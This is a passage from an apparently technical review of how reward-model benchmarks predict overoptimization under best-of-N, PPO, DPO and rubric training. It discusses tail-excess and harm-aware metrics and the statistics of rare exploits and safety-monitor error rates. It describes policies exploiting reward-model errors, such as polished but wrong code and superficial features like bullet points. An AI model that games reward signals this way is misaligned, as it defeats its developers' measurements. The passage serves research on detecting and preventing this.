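| Rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine from various models | Correct one beats all nine | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Three from various models | Three from various models | Share of nine pairs | 0.89 | 0.71 |
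| Three from various models | Three from various models | Every correct one beats every incorrect one | 0.94 | 0.84 |

In the best designs, correct and incorrect responses are similar in everything but correctness. In RewardBench's test, however, human solutions averaged 219 tokens, while machine-written ones averaged 407 because they spelled out every step. A reward model could therefore pass or fail by favoring shorter or longer solutions. One small reward model based on Pythia scored 95% on that test but only 20% after GPT-4o rewrote the human solutions. It also gave the worst results of all 14 reward models in best-of-64 sampling.

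The best designs also compare several responses per prompt and take them from many language models. Restyling a single wrong answer three times adds little, because all three versions contain the same mistake. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) removes irrelevant differences from pairs that test personal preferences. Human raters scored both responses in its pairs highly for general quality, but only one met the particular user's criteria. The paper reports that accuracy on these pairs predicts both best-of-N and PPO results better than accuracy on earlier personalization benchmarks does.

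Even with identical responses, the scoring rule affects how well accuracy predicts overoptimization. Scoring by the share of pairs won gave an r² of 0.85, while requiring a correct response to beat all nine incorrect ones gave 0.94. By the earlier argument about thresholds, the stricter rule puts nearly 9% of its weight on false-positive rates below 1%, compared with 1% for an average over pairs. This is some evidence that giving more weight to low false-positive rates improves predictions, though nine incorrect responses still test only the more common errors.

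### A prediction of γ is not a prediction of PPO

A test that correlates with γ is useful only if γ correlates with policy quality. For best-of-64 that second correlation was strong, partly because γ is itself computed from best-of-N on the same 500 problems. It also held on a separate set of Chinese college entrance questions. For PPO, r² was above 0.7.

Designs with a higher r² for γ also predicted PPO better up to a point, after which the relationship reversed. The best predictor of PPO had an r² above 0.83, while a design whose r² with γ was close to 0.9 reached only 0.74 for PPO. Kim and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law and advise against designing benchmarks to match γ as closely as possible. They also suggest that PPO benefits more from a steady learning signal than from strict ranking. The rule that every correct response must win predicts best-of-N well, but it gives no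 credit to a reward model that gets most of the order right.

The evidence for the reversal is weak. Kim and colleagues had the resources to run PPO with only ten reward models for one policy and nine for the other. After PPO, the MetaMATH policies solved between 26.0% and 30.2% of the problems, while best-of-64 results ranged from 26.2% to 56.2% across the reward models. With 500 problems, each result has a standard error of about two percentage points, so much of the variation in the PPO results may be noise. With so few reward models, chance could easily produce the difference between 0.74 and 0.83.

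The researchers also tried their approach on code and safety, using nine reward models and best-of-16. On code, a test with three correct and three incorrect responses from various models predicted results better than RewardBench or RM-Bench. On safety, the same type of test had a Spearman correlation with results above 0.6, but r² was not significant. RM-Bench scores had a strong negative correlation with safety results, so choosing the reward model with the highest score would have led to worse behavior.

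### The case for averages

Some of the best evidence for ordinary averages comes from Preference Proxy Evaluations, a benchmark that Frick and colleagues built from human votes and automatically checked answers. They used nine reward models to train nine copies of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, then collected 12,190 votes on the results from members of the public on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two anonymous models. No other study discussed here judges the trained policies by human votes.

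The training method was direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from a fixed set of response pairs instead of new responses written during training. For each of 8,000 prompts, the starting policy wrote 16 responses. The response each reward model scored highest became the preferred response, and a response from a randomly chosen rank became the rejected one.

On the automatically checked answers, AUC correlated with the human ratings better than the other metrics did, including two that measure best-of-N selection directly: the reward model's best result up to N = 32 and its result at N = 32. Pairwise accuracy on human votes predicted the ratings even better, with a correlation of 0.77. People do not always prefer the correct answer, so a test based on votes has an advantage when votes also decide the outcome.

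The differences among the metrics for checked answers are small. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* lists the scores of all nine reward models. Averaged over the five subjects, AUC correlates with the human ratings at 0.63, pairwise accuracy at 0.60 and the best-of-N score at 0.59. Without the best reward model, Athene-RM-70B, the correlation for AUC drops to 0.38. Even the correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.95, because there are only nine reward models. The policies were also close in quality. The best would beat the worst in about 56% of votes, and four of the nine were rated slightly lower than the model they were trained from.

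Frick and colleagues found some evidence that averaging across categories loses information. They divided the human votes into categories such as mathematics, coding and hard prompts, and rescaled the scores so that categories were comparable. Summarizing each reward model by one of its weaker categories instead of by its average improved the prediction for nearly every metric, and the correlation for accuracy peaked at 0.80. Their explanation is that training can exploit a weakness in any domain.

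The improvement from 0.77 to 0.80 means little with only nine reward models. The agreement among metrics is also weaker evidence than it seems, because all of them were computed on the same nine models. A category score is still an average, so it can reveal that a reward model is bad at mathematics but not that it makes a handful of extreme errors.

The larger limitation is that in DPO the policy never writes new responses for the reward model to score, so it cannot find an exploit and then produce more like it. The strongest selection in the procedure is the choice of one response from 16, and only about 15% of the chosen responses fall in the top 1% of scores. Frick and colleagues warn that their best-of-N measures may be more useful for methods with a higher risk of overoptimization.

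RewardBench did badly even in this mild setting. Among these high-scoring reward models, a better RewardBench score went with a worse trained policy.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

According to *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), Malik and colleagues found that scores on the successor, RewardBench 2, correlated strongly with best-of-N results but often failed to predict the quality of policies trained by reinforcement learning.

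Lai and colleagues then found a case of this failure in generative reward models, which are language models that write an explanation before naming the better of two responses. Two of these models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, had almost identical accuracy on three benchmarks. Lai and colleagues used each one to train the same eight-billion-parameter policy under the same conditions, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general ability, science, coding and instruction following, but the average score of the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed on the same tests.

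The two judges gave different explanations. In one example from the paper, someone describes freezing during a presentation. The better reply is sympathetic and happens to use bullet points, while the worse one is clinical. A judge that prefers the first reply because of its bullet points has picked the right response for a reason that won't generalize, and a policy can learn to add bullet points to everything.

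Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each pair, then check whether the judge's explanation named the same decisive factors. The table shows each judge's accuracy and the share of its correct choices whose explanations failed this check.

| Benchmark | RRM-32B accuracy | Qwen3-14B accuracy | RRM-32B unsound | Qwen3-14B unsound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.7% | 74.1% | 59% | 40% |
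| RewardBench 2 | 88.5% | 87.9% | 37% | 20% |
| Human votes from Preference Proxy Evaluations | 65.1% | 65.2% | 62% | 37% |

In one study, accuracy correlated with the quality of the final policy at between 0.22 and 0.38, depending on the benchmark, across the reward models tested in training. The correlation rose to between 0.92 and 0.96 when a choice was counted as correct only if its explanation was also sound.

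Much of that contrast comes from RRM-32B alone. For the other six reward models, the published results give a correlation of 0.81 for plain accuracy on HelpSteer3 and 0.90 for the stricter score. On the other two benchmarks, the correlation is about 0.65 for plain accuracy, and 0.81 and 0.92 for the stricter score. Plain accuracy therefore predicted performance fairly well among the reward models that worked, but it did not reveal that RRM-32B would fail. For a developer who wants to avoid a collapse, that failure matters more than the correlation among the other six.

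The stricter score also has weaknesses. Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations and judged whether the reward model's explanations matched them, and there can be more than one good reason to prefer a response. The score also gave at least one wrong prediction. When Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B further to pick the right response, without checking its reasons, its stricter score on HelpSteer3 fell from 44.5% to 40.1%, but the policy trained with it scored slightly higher, at 59.4 instead of 59.1. The metric applies directly only to reward models that generate explanations.

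More than a third of RRM-32B's correct choices rested on an unsound explanation, even on the benchmark where it did best. Pairwise accuracy misses these errors because, in the test pairs, the response with the superficial feature is usually also the better one. During training, the policy learns to produce the feature without the quality it usually accompanies. A sample of extreme scores from the starting policy might also miss the errors if that policy has not yet learned to do this.

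### Slow learning and overoptimization

A policy can also perform badly because it has barely learned anything. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that this can happen even with a perfectly accurate reward model. The more a response's reward exceeds that of the policy's other responses, the more reinforcement learning raises its probability. If a reward model gives 0.501 to a good answer and 0.500 to a bad one, it ranks them correctly but provides almost no push toward the good one.

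The relevant quantity is the reward variance, the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the current policy's responses to the same prompt. It equals half the mean squared difference between the scores of two random responses:

Var(r) = ½ · E[(r(response 1) − r(response 2))²]

The theorem gives a lower bound on the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount. The bound is proportional to Var(r)^(−1/3), with the variance averaged over the training prompts. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. The bound applies to the true reward as well as the proxy. A low variance makes the gradient small, and the proof shows that the gradient also cannot grow quickly during training.

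Accuracy depends only on the order in which a reward model ranks responses, while reward variance also depends on how far apart their scores are, so one does not determine the other. A second theorem gives an extreme case in which training with a perfectly accurate reward model takes arbitrarily long to improve the policy, while training with an almost completely inaccurate one improves it quickly because that model scores a single good response much higher than any other. The proof assumes a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every response. Reward variance also depends on the policy, so the best reward model for one policy may be a poor choice for another.

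The experiments used a 2.8-billion-parameter policy and a high-quality reward model as the true reward. The researchers trained five proxies on different mixtures of data. They also made a sixth reward model by compressing the true reward's scores without changing their order. They put all the reward models on a common scale first, because multiplying the scores by a constant would otherwise change the variance.

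After one pass through the training prompts, the improvement in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The negative correlation is partly due to the artificial sixth reward model, which has perfect accuracy and was included because the policy learns slowly from it. More tellingly, some proxies with accuracies of about 65% initially improved the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself.

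That advantage did not last, because with more training the true reward leveled off sooner under the proxies and in some cases began to fall. When learning is slow, the proxy reward and the true reward both rise slowly and further training helps, whereas in overoptimization only the proxy reward keeps rising, and further training either doesn't help or lowers the true reward. Researchers cannot distinguish the two if they measure only the final policy after a fixed amount of training, which may be one reason why accuracy predicts PPO results less well than best-of-N results. Best-of-N avoids this problem because a perfectly accurate reward model always selects the best response available, however small the gaps in reward.

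High variance doesn't guarantee safety either. In tests with public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gains in proxy reward, but true reward did not rise to match because the model was inaccurate. High variance can even come from a few exploits. If 0.5% of responses score ten standard deviations above the mean of the others, they increase the variance by about half. The reward model would then look like a better teacher by this measure, even though much of its signal would favor the exploits.

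Plotting the true reward against KL divergence instead of training steps, as Gao and colleagues did, helps separate slow learning from overoptimization. A policy that learns slowly from a reward model takes longer to reach a given divergence, but its true reward at that divergence may still be high. In the experiments on reward variance, policies trained with more accurate reward models typically reached the same true reward with less divergence from the starting policy, even when they took more steps.

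## Tests of metrics that weight errors by where they fall

If optimization mainly exploits errors at the top of the score range, a metric that measures only those errors should predict the damage better than pairwise accuracy does. Researchers have tested this on best-of-N, ordinary reinforcement learning and training with rubrics. The results support the theory less clearly than one might expect.

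### Tail excess

Gui and colleagues propose a metric called tail excess, which is the mean true reward of the highest-scoring responses minus the mean true reward of all responses. If Q(u) is again the mean true reward at score quantile u, the tail excess for the top share t is

tail excess = (1/t) · ∫ Q(u) du − mean true reward, with u running from 1 − t to 1

Computing the metric requires a pool of responses to each prompt, each labeled for correctness. For each prompt, one averages the true reward of the few highest-scoring responses and subtracts the average for the whole pool. The metric is the mean of these differences over all prompts. Gui and colleagues mostly use the top four of 32 responses, so t is 1/8.

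The ten responses from the first section show how much the choice of t matters. Half of them are good. The top five include four good ones, which gives a tail excess of 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. The top two, A and B, give 0, and A alone gives −0.5.

When responses are simply right or wrong, the average for the top responses is their precision. Tail excess is then the amount by which this precision exceeds the share of correct responses in the pool. For one prompt with a share p of correct responses, it can also be written as

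tail excess = p(1 − p) · (sensitivity − false-positive rate)/t

with both rates taken at the threshold that exactly the top share t exceeds. A negative value therefore means that the ROC curve is below the chance line at that threshold.

Like AUC and best-of-N, tail excess depends only on the order of the scores, so order-preserving rescaling doesn't change it. The expected true reward of best-of-N is also a weighted average of Q, but its weights rise smoothly instead of starting at a cutoff. For best-of-8, roughly the top eighth matters most.

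### Sixty-five combinations of task and reward model

Gui and colleagues tested the metric on real reward models, using responses that Frick and colleagues had published. The responses cover five tasks: competition mathematics, graduate-level science, general exam questions, instruction following and MBPP+, a set of short Python programming problems. Each task has about 500 prompts with 32 responses each, written by four language models from 2024. With 13 reward models, this gives 65 combinations of model and task.

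Tail excess was negative in only six of them, all on MBPP+:

| Reward model on MBPP+ | Rank accuracy | Tail excess | Best N | Accuracy lost from best N to N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 53.7% | −0.014 | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.4% | −0.028 | 2 | 4.3 points |
| Nemotron-340B | 47.7% | −0.068 | 1 | 7.6 points |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46.4% | −0.039 | 1 | 4.5 points |
| InternLM2-7B | 45.2% | −0.114 | 1 | 17.1 points |
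| Starling-7B | 38.7% | −0.157 | 1 | 16.5 points |

The incorrect programs with the highest scores looked polished. They were about 13% longer than other incorrect programs, and more of them were valid Python and came with an explanation outside the code. Fewer of them contained examples or assertions.

These reward models also rank badly overall, so pairwise accuracy would have revealed the problem too. Four of them order fewer than half of the pairs correctly, and for those four any selection makes results worse. The two that order just over half correctly do best at N = 2, as expected from the best-of-2 formula. Only Eurus-7B had a statistically clear rise followed by a fall, the usual pattern of overoptimization.

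The failures also depended on which language model wrote the programs. For Eurus-7B, tail excess was +0.130 on programs by Llama 3 8B and −0.127 on programs by Claude 3 Haiku. The other five values also changed sign between language models. A reward model that passes this test with one policy may therefore fail it with another.

### Predicting where a cap on N helps

Gui and colleagues then tested whether tail excess predicts where limiting N would help. They split the prompts for each combination in half. On one half, they computed tail excess and chose the best cap on N from eight values between 1 and 32. On the other half, they measured how much accuracy the cap gained over best-of-32. They repeated this with the halves swapped, which gave 130 cases. The gain was clearly above zero in nine of them, eight on MBPP+ and one on the graduate-level science questions.

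| Predictor | AUC | 95% interval | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low tail excess | 0.983 | 0.954–0.998 | 0.825 |
| Low rank accuracy | 0.972 | 0.927–0.995 | 0.747 |
| Wide spread among the top scores | 0.355 | 0.133–0.589 | 0.057 |

Nine positive cases and 121 negative ones make 1,089 pairs. Tail excess misordered about 19 of them and rank accuracy about 30. The 95% interval for the difference in AUC is −0.003 to 0.042, which includes zero, and the difference in average precision is also within error.

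Even this small lead for tail excess depends on the choice of the top four responses. With the top two, its AUC is 0.972 and its average precision is 0.749, practically the same as for rank accuracy. With the top eight, they are 0.976 and 0.771. Both metrics also predict the size of the gain only weakly, with Spearman correlations of 0.254 for tail excess and 0.258 for rank accuracy. Gui and colleagues accept that ordinary ranking quality can predict the problem in practice.

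The third predictor uses only the scores, so it needs no correctness labels. Its AUC is worse than chance, although the interval includes 0.5. The two lopsided scorers with an AUC of 0.90 show why such a statistic can mislead. With b = 0.5, the scores have a long upper tail because some correct responses score extremely high. A rule that treats a long upper tail as a warning would reject this scorer, although it is the better of the two for best-of-N.

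The stopping rule by Yano and colleagues also uses only scores, without labels, but it recovered some of the lost accuracy. However, it assumes that correct responses have a higher mean score than incorrect ones. This assumption fails for a reward model like Starling-7B on MBPP+, which usually scores the wrong program higher.

Capping N wherever tail excess was negative raised accuracy by an average of 0.85 percentage points over the 65 combinations. Nearly all of this gain came from the six combinations in the table, where accuracy rose by an average of 9.2 points. For the four reward models whose best N is 1, the cap means not using the reward model at all.

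A softer method did about as well as the cap. It draws one of the 32 responses at random, with a probability that grows exponentially with the response's rank, at a rate tuned on the other half of the prompts. It gained 0.68 points overall and 9.2 points in the six combinations. Unlike this method, the cap leaves best-of-32 unchanged wherever tail excess is positive.

### A decline caused by the input format

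In a separate experiment, Gui and colleagues made a reward model fail by changing only its input. A seven-billion-parameter Qwen model generated 256 answers to each of 500 competition mathematics problems. The eight-billion-parameter Tulu 3 reward model then scored the same answers in four formats. Three of the formats omitted the original question. In the "answer only" format, the reward model received the answer as if the user had written it. Another format replaced the question with a placeholder, and the last paired each answer with the question from a different problem.

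| Input to the reward model | Rank accuracy | Tail excess, top 1% | Best N | Accuracy lost by N = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 74.1% | +0.054 | 64 | 0.5 points (within error) |
| Answer only | 58.1% | −0.031 | 4 | 6.0 points |
| Placeholder and answer | 69.8% | +0.049 | 96 | 0.8 points (within error) |
| Wrong question and answer | 61.3% | +0.023 | 16 | 1.0 points (within error) |

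The missing question can't fully explain the failure, because performance with a placeholder was nearly normal. The change of role from an assistant's reply to a user's message probably contributed. Longer answers were not the cause, since the top 1% of answers in the failing format were shorter than the rest. They were also less likely to mark a final result.

Tail excess separates the failing format from the others more clearly than rank accuracy does. Rank accuracy was only three points lower with the answer alone than with the wrong question, but only the answer-alone format produced a clear decline and a negative tail excess. On a set of grade-school problems, Tulu 3's rank accuracy with the answer alone was even lower, at 56.9%, yet accuracy at N = 256 was only 0.2 points below its peak.

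Even this failure was not confined to extreme scores. A more exact calculation gives a best N of 3, which means Q begins to fall near the 75th percentile. The original experiment tested 16 combinations of task, reward model and format, and only this one showed a clear decline.

### Which errors matter in reinforcement learning

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyze which errors matter for policy-gradient methods, the family of reinforcement learning algorithms that includes PPO. In their simplest model, each response has its own adjustable score inside the policy, called a logit, and a higher logit makes the response more likely. During training, the logit changes at the rate

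rate = probability of the response · (its reward − the policy's mean reward)

A common response with a fairly good reward can therefore gain probability faster than a rare one with the best reward. In one of their examples, the best response has a reward of 1 and a starting probability of 5%, a mediocre response has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 50%, and all others have a reward of −1. The mean reward is then 0, so the logit of the best response grows at a rate of 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, and that of the mediocre response at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. The policy first concentrates on the mediocre response and takes a long time to leave it.

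If a reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, the mean reward falls to −0.9. The best response's logit then grows at a rate of 0.095 and the mediocre one's shrinks, so the policy moves toward the best response without first favoring the mediocre one. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved by such an error can be arbitrarily large if the best response is rare enough at the start.

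From this analysis they derive several types of error:

| Error by the reward model | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| A bad response scores higher than the best one | Harmful, because the policy may converge on the bad response |
| A common bad response scores above average but below the best one | Harmful, because the policy may stall there |
| A response other than the best gets a wrong score that is below average | Usually harmless, because the response loses probability anyway |
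| A response that the starting policy almost never writes gets a wrong score | Harmless if the response is rare enough for the length of training |
| A common mediocre response scores too low | Can be helpful, because the policy avoids stalling there |

The theorem behind the fourth row assumes rewards between −1 and 1 and requires a starting probability that shrinks exponentially as training gets longer. So although the row seems to contradict the idea that rare errors are dangerous, it gives little reassurance about long training runs or reward models with unlimited scores.

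An experiment with Qwen3-1.7B shows the danger of stalling. Each prompt came with two instructions, such as starting the response with a verb. When following one instruction earned half the reward, the policy sometimes learned only the easier one. Rewarding only responses that followed both could teach it both, but in one such setting this worked in only about half of the runs, and in the rest the policy learned neither. When the two instructions were about equally easy at the start, both kinds of reward tended to work.

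### Harm-aware accuracy

Shang and colleagues turn the third row of the table into a metric. Ordinary accuracy counts a test item as correct if the preferred response outscores every rejected one. Harm-aware accuracy also accepts it if every rejected response scores below the policy's average for that prompt:

highest rejected score < max(preferred score, policy's mean score)

They estimate the mean score from ten responses by the policy. In the example from the first section, the ten scores average 1.2. The bad response F wrongly outscores G, but its score of 0.9 is below average, so the metric counts the pair as correct. The five pairs that A wins with a score of 4.8 still count as errors. Harm-aware accuracy over all 25 pairs is therefore 20/25 = 0.80, compared with 0.76 for ordinary accuracy.

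This metric measures errors in the upper part of the score range rather than in the extreme tail. All errors above the average count equally, so A's lead over B counts no more than a narrow mistake between two slightly above-average responses. The metric also depends on the size of the scores. If A had scored 480, the average would be 48.7, and the metric would ignore every error by a response other than A.

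To test the metric, Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models on about 10,000 prompts, using another reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. This table shows the Spearman correlations, calculated from their published results, between each metric and the improvement in true reward. The last two columns show how much of the best available improvement a developer would lose by choosing the reward model that scores highest on each metric.

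| Policy | Correlation, ordinary | Correlation, harm-aware | Loss, ordinary | Loss, harm-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.14 | 0.29 | 26% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.11 | about 0.4 | 18% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-1B | −0.21 | −0.19 | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.34 | 0.34 | 3% | 3% |

The metric helped with the two Llama policies. Much of the improvement on the smaller one came from RM-Gemma-2B, which had the lowest ordinary accuracy of the 13 reward models but trained the third-best policy. Nearly 40% of its errors fell below the policy's average, and discounting them raised its accuracy from 77.8% to 86.4%. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the metric discounted almost no errors, probably because the rejected responses in the test data were better than this untuned model's own responses and therefore scored above its average.

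With 13 reward models, even a correlation of 0.4 is uncertain, and both metrics missed the worst failures. InternLM2-1.8B's ordinary accuracy was 82.8%, in the middle of the group, and its harm-aware accuracy was also unremarkable. Training the smaller Llama policy with it lowered the true reward by 1.9 points, while training with each of the other reward models raised it by 0.3 to 0.5. A GPT model compared the policy's responses from before and after training with InternLM2-1.8B, and preferred the later ones in fewer than 1% of cases. The Qwen policy also got worse with this reward model, but the OLMo policy improved more with it than with any other.

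Shang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to test items whose responses the policy was more likely to write, but this did not consistently help. The choice of prompts made a larger difference. Accuracy on the training prompts predicted the results much better than accuracy on RewardBench 2 did. Shang and colleagues suggest that rankings alone may contain too little information about the true reward for any metric of this kind to be reliable.

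### Rubrics refined on excellent responses

Zhang and colleagues instead tried to improve a reward where, according to their theory, errors matter most. GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each prompt, then compared two strong responses and added or changed criteria to tell them apart. The "good" responses came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the "great" ones from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a longer version, GPT-4.1 repeated the comparison over four pairs, each time using the two responses that scored highest on the current rubric. The most diverse version drew on 16 responses per prompt from a wider set of strong models.

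The researchers used each set of rubrics to train Qwen3-8B-Base, then had GPT-4.1 compare the resulting policy's answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a finished model of the same size. The last two columns show how often the rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 on pairs of stronger and weaker responses.

| Rubrics | Wins, general prompts | Wins, health | Wins, finance | Agreement, stronger responses | Agreement, weaker responses |
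|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not refined | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| One good pair | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| One great pair | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Four great pairs | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Four great and diverse pairs | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% | 47.9% | 69.8% |

The rubrics can score below 50% because a tie counts as a disagreement. In longer training runs on health and finance, policies trained with unrefined rubrics or a single refinement peaked early and then declined rapidly. Policies trained with the diverse rubrics began to decline much later.

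The comparison between one good pair and one great pair fits the tail account best. The great pair led to higher agreement on stronger responses, slightly lower agreement on weaker ones, and a better policy in all three fields. But each agreement figure comes from 1,000 prompts and has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so chance could produce differences nearly as large as these. In the last step of the table, agreement on stronger responses fell slightly while the policy improved, contrary to the tail account.

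The support is also indirect for other reasons. The experiment varied which responses GPT-4.1 saw, not the errors at high scores, and refinement over four pairs improved agreement on weaker responses too. The "stronger" responses were ordinary ones from Qwen3-8B, not the top few percent of the policy's own responses. GPT-4.1 also wrote the rubrics and judged most of the results, although scores on health and finance benchmarks with expert-written rubrics showed a similar pattern.

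Other research on rubrics suggests different causes of overoptimization. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes part of it to adding up the criteria, while Mahmoud and colleagues point to a shortage of criteria that penalize faults. In their experiment, training raised the share of satisfied criteria from 28% to 43% among those that reward including something, but the share fell from 52% to 50% among those about avoiding something. The shortage probably doesn't explain the advantage of using pairs of great responses, since GPT-4.1 added penalties more often when comparing good responses than when comparing great ones.

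### Better prediction or a better location

This evidence gives only indirect support to the idea that tail metrics predict overoptimization better than averages do. Harm-aware accuracy improved the correlation for two of four policies, and Wen and colleagues found that pairs of high-ranking and middle-ranking responses best predicted the outcome of PPO, but neither result concerns extreme scores. The only direct comparison between tail excess and rank accuracy ended in a tie.

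A metric that matches the decision can still reveal differences that pairwise accuracy misses. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) studies reward models used to filter training data, where responses to different prompts compete with one another. Its metric is the mean quality of the top-scoring 30% of all responses. In one experiment, a reward model that ignored differences between prompts had the highest pairwise accuracy, 76.1% against 75.3%, but selected responses rated 0.12 points lower on a scale from 0 to 4. Choosing among nine scorers by this metric instead of pairwise accuracy improved the selected responses by only 0.04 points. The advantage disappeared when prompts whose responses all had the same rating were excluded.

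The other reading, which fits the results of Gui and colleagues better, is that tail metrics mainly show where in the score range a failure lies and at what N it appears. Rank accuracy can indicate that a reward model is weak, but it doesn't give a value for N. The labeled pool required for tail excess can also be used to find this value directly. With 32 labeled responses to each prompt, a developer can calculate the expected accuracy of best-of-N for every N up to 32 and choose the N with the highest. Tail excess then summarizes one part of the curve of accuracy against N.

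The tie between the two metrics may also reflect the kind of failures in the data. All six reward models with a negative tail excess ranked badly throughout the score range, so either metric could find them. A reward model that ranks well and fails only at the very top is more worrying, but the top four of 32 responses are too broad a range to test for this. In the earlier example with exploits in 0.5% of responses, the exploits make up only 4% of the top eighth. They lower its tail excess from about 0.48 to 0.44, too small a drop to raise concern, although best-of-256 is correct only 28% of the time. The tail excess of the top 0.5% would be −0.5, but measuring it within each prompt requires at least 200 labeled responses per prompt.

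## How to measure and report errors too rare for an ordinary test set

A test set of several hundred responses will probably include a failure that occurs at a rate of 1 in 200, like the exploits in the earlier example, but probably not one that occurs at a rate of 1 in 10,000. If the test set misses the rarer failure, the measured error rate will be zero, even though a policy that writes millions of responses will produce that failure hundreds of times.

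### The rule of three

If each item has a probability p of being an error, the chance that n independent items contain no errors is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that would still give such a clean result 5% of the time is

95% upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

A monitor with no false positives on 300 harmless prompts could have a false-positive rate of up to 1%. To lower that bound to 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 harmless prompts with no false positives. With one false positive, the bound is 4.7 divided by the number of prompts, so a bound of 0.1% takes about 4,700 prompts. Estimating a rate takes far more data than bounding it. To measure a rate of 0.1% to within about 40% of its value, the tester needs about 25 false positives, and so about 25,000 harmless prompts.

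Drug-safety researchers use the rule of three for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also applies to subgroups. If only 150 of the 3,000 prompts are in Portuguese, the bound for Portuguese is 2%, not 0.1%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* says that readers who see "no events" should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. For a reward model, the equivalent question is whether the people checking the responses would have recognized an exploit.

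The rule also assumes the items are independent. Tehabsim and colleagues found that the published prompts in SAA, one of their attack families, all contained the same underlying request and differed mainly in the text added at the end. Hundreds of such prompts provide little more evidence about other requests than one does. The researchers therefore built a new set with 850 different requests.

### Thresholds that depend on a few items

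Sensitivity at a 1% false-positive rate depends on the threshold, which depends on the few highest-scoring negatives. The table shows the effect for the scorer with an AUC of 0.90 and equal spreads, whose true sensitivity at that rate is 30%. In each row, the tester sets the threshold so that exactly 1% of the test negatives score above it.

| Negatives in the test set | Negatives above the threshold | True false-positive rate (95% range) | Sensitivity at those rates |
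|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 | 0.3–3.6% | 18–50% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.5–1.8% | 23–39% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.8–1.2% | 28–33% |

These ranges assume an unlimited supply of positives. With only 200, chance adds about six percentage points in either direction. The first row matches the 200 curated prompts on which Tehabsim and colleagues set some of their thresholds.

Researchers often calculate confidence intervals by bootstrapping, but a bootstrap resample contains only items that are already in the test set. If an exploit occurs once in 1,000 responses, a test set of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none. In that case, every resample also contains none, and the bootstrap interval for the exploit rate is zero to zero. The rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.3%.

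### Wrong labels

A small share of wrong labels can hide a low error rate. Suppose a test set has 10,000 prompts labeled harmless, but 1% of them are harmful. A monitor with a true false-positive rate of 0.1% and a sensitivity of 90% flags about 10 of the truly harmless prompts and 90 of the mislabeled ones. Its measured false-positive rate is 1.0%, ten times the true rate. A monitor with the same true false-positive rate that caught only half of the harmful prompts would look better, with a measured rate of 0.6%.

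Label errors also inflate the miss rate. If 1% of the prompts labeled harmful are really harmless, a monitor that misses 0.1% of harmful prompts will appear to miss 1.1%.

Many evaluations now use a language model as the judge. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) points out that the judge's errors bias the measured rate and that such evaluations usually give no confidence interval. It proposes estimating the judge's sensitivity and specificity on items that people have also labeled, then using those estimates to correct the measured rate.

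This correction works poorly for very rare errors. Suppose 0.1% of a reward model's top-scoring responses are bad, and the judge wrongly fails 1% of good ones. The judge then fails about 1.1% of the responses. If the judge failed ten of 1,000 responses that people had labeled good, the true rate at which it fails good responses could be between 0.5% and 1.8%. The corrected share of bad responses could therefore be between zero and 0.6%.

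*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares six ways to estimate a rate from a judge's labels, in simulations where people label 20 to 200 items. That many labels may be enough to estimate ordinary accuracy, but a judge that agreed with all 200 human labels could still have an error rate of 1.5%.

It is usually better to have people recheck every item the scorer flags, whatever its label. In the example with 10,000 prompts, they would read about 100 and remove the 90 that inflated the rate. For a filter, they would recheck the lowest-scoring items labeled harmful.

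The labels must also measure the right thing. Tehabsim and colleagues checked the harm labels for two public benchmarks, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, and found that the labels did not reliably track harm that someone could act on. They therefore described their sensitivity figures as the share of attack prompts detected, not the share of harmful outputs prevented.

### Labeling the top of a large pool

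Because scoring a response costs much less than having a person check it, a tester can draw many responses to each prompt, score them all and label only the highest-scoring ones. In a pool of 1,000 responses to one prompt, the exploits from the earlier example would be roughly the top five, so labeling the top ten would reveal them.

The pool also gives an estimate of best-of-N accuracy for any N up to its size K. Gui and colleagues use the formula

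V(N) = Σ r₍ⱼ₎ · C(j − 1, N − 1) / C(K, N), with j running from N to K

Here r₍ⱼ₎ is the true reward of the response with the jth lowest score, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the probability that this response wins when N responses are drawn from the pool. For K = 1,000 and N = 100, the top 50 responses provide more than 99% of the winners, so labeling only those 50 is nearly enough to calculate the accuracy of best-of-100.

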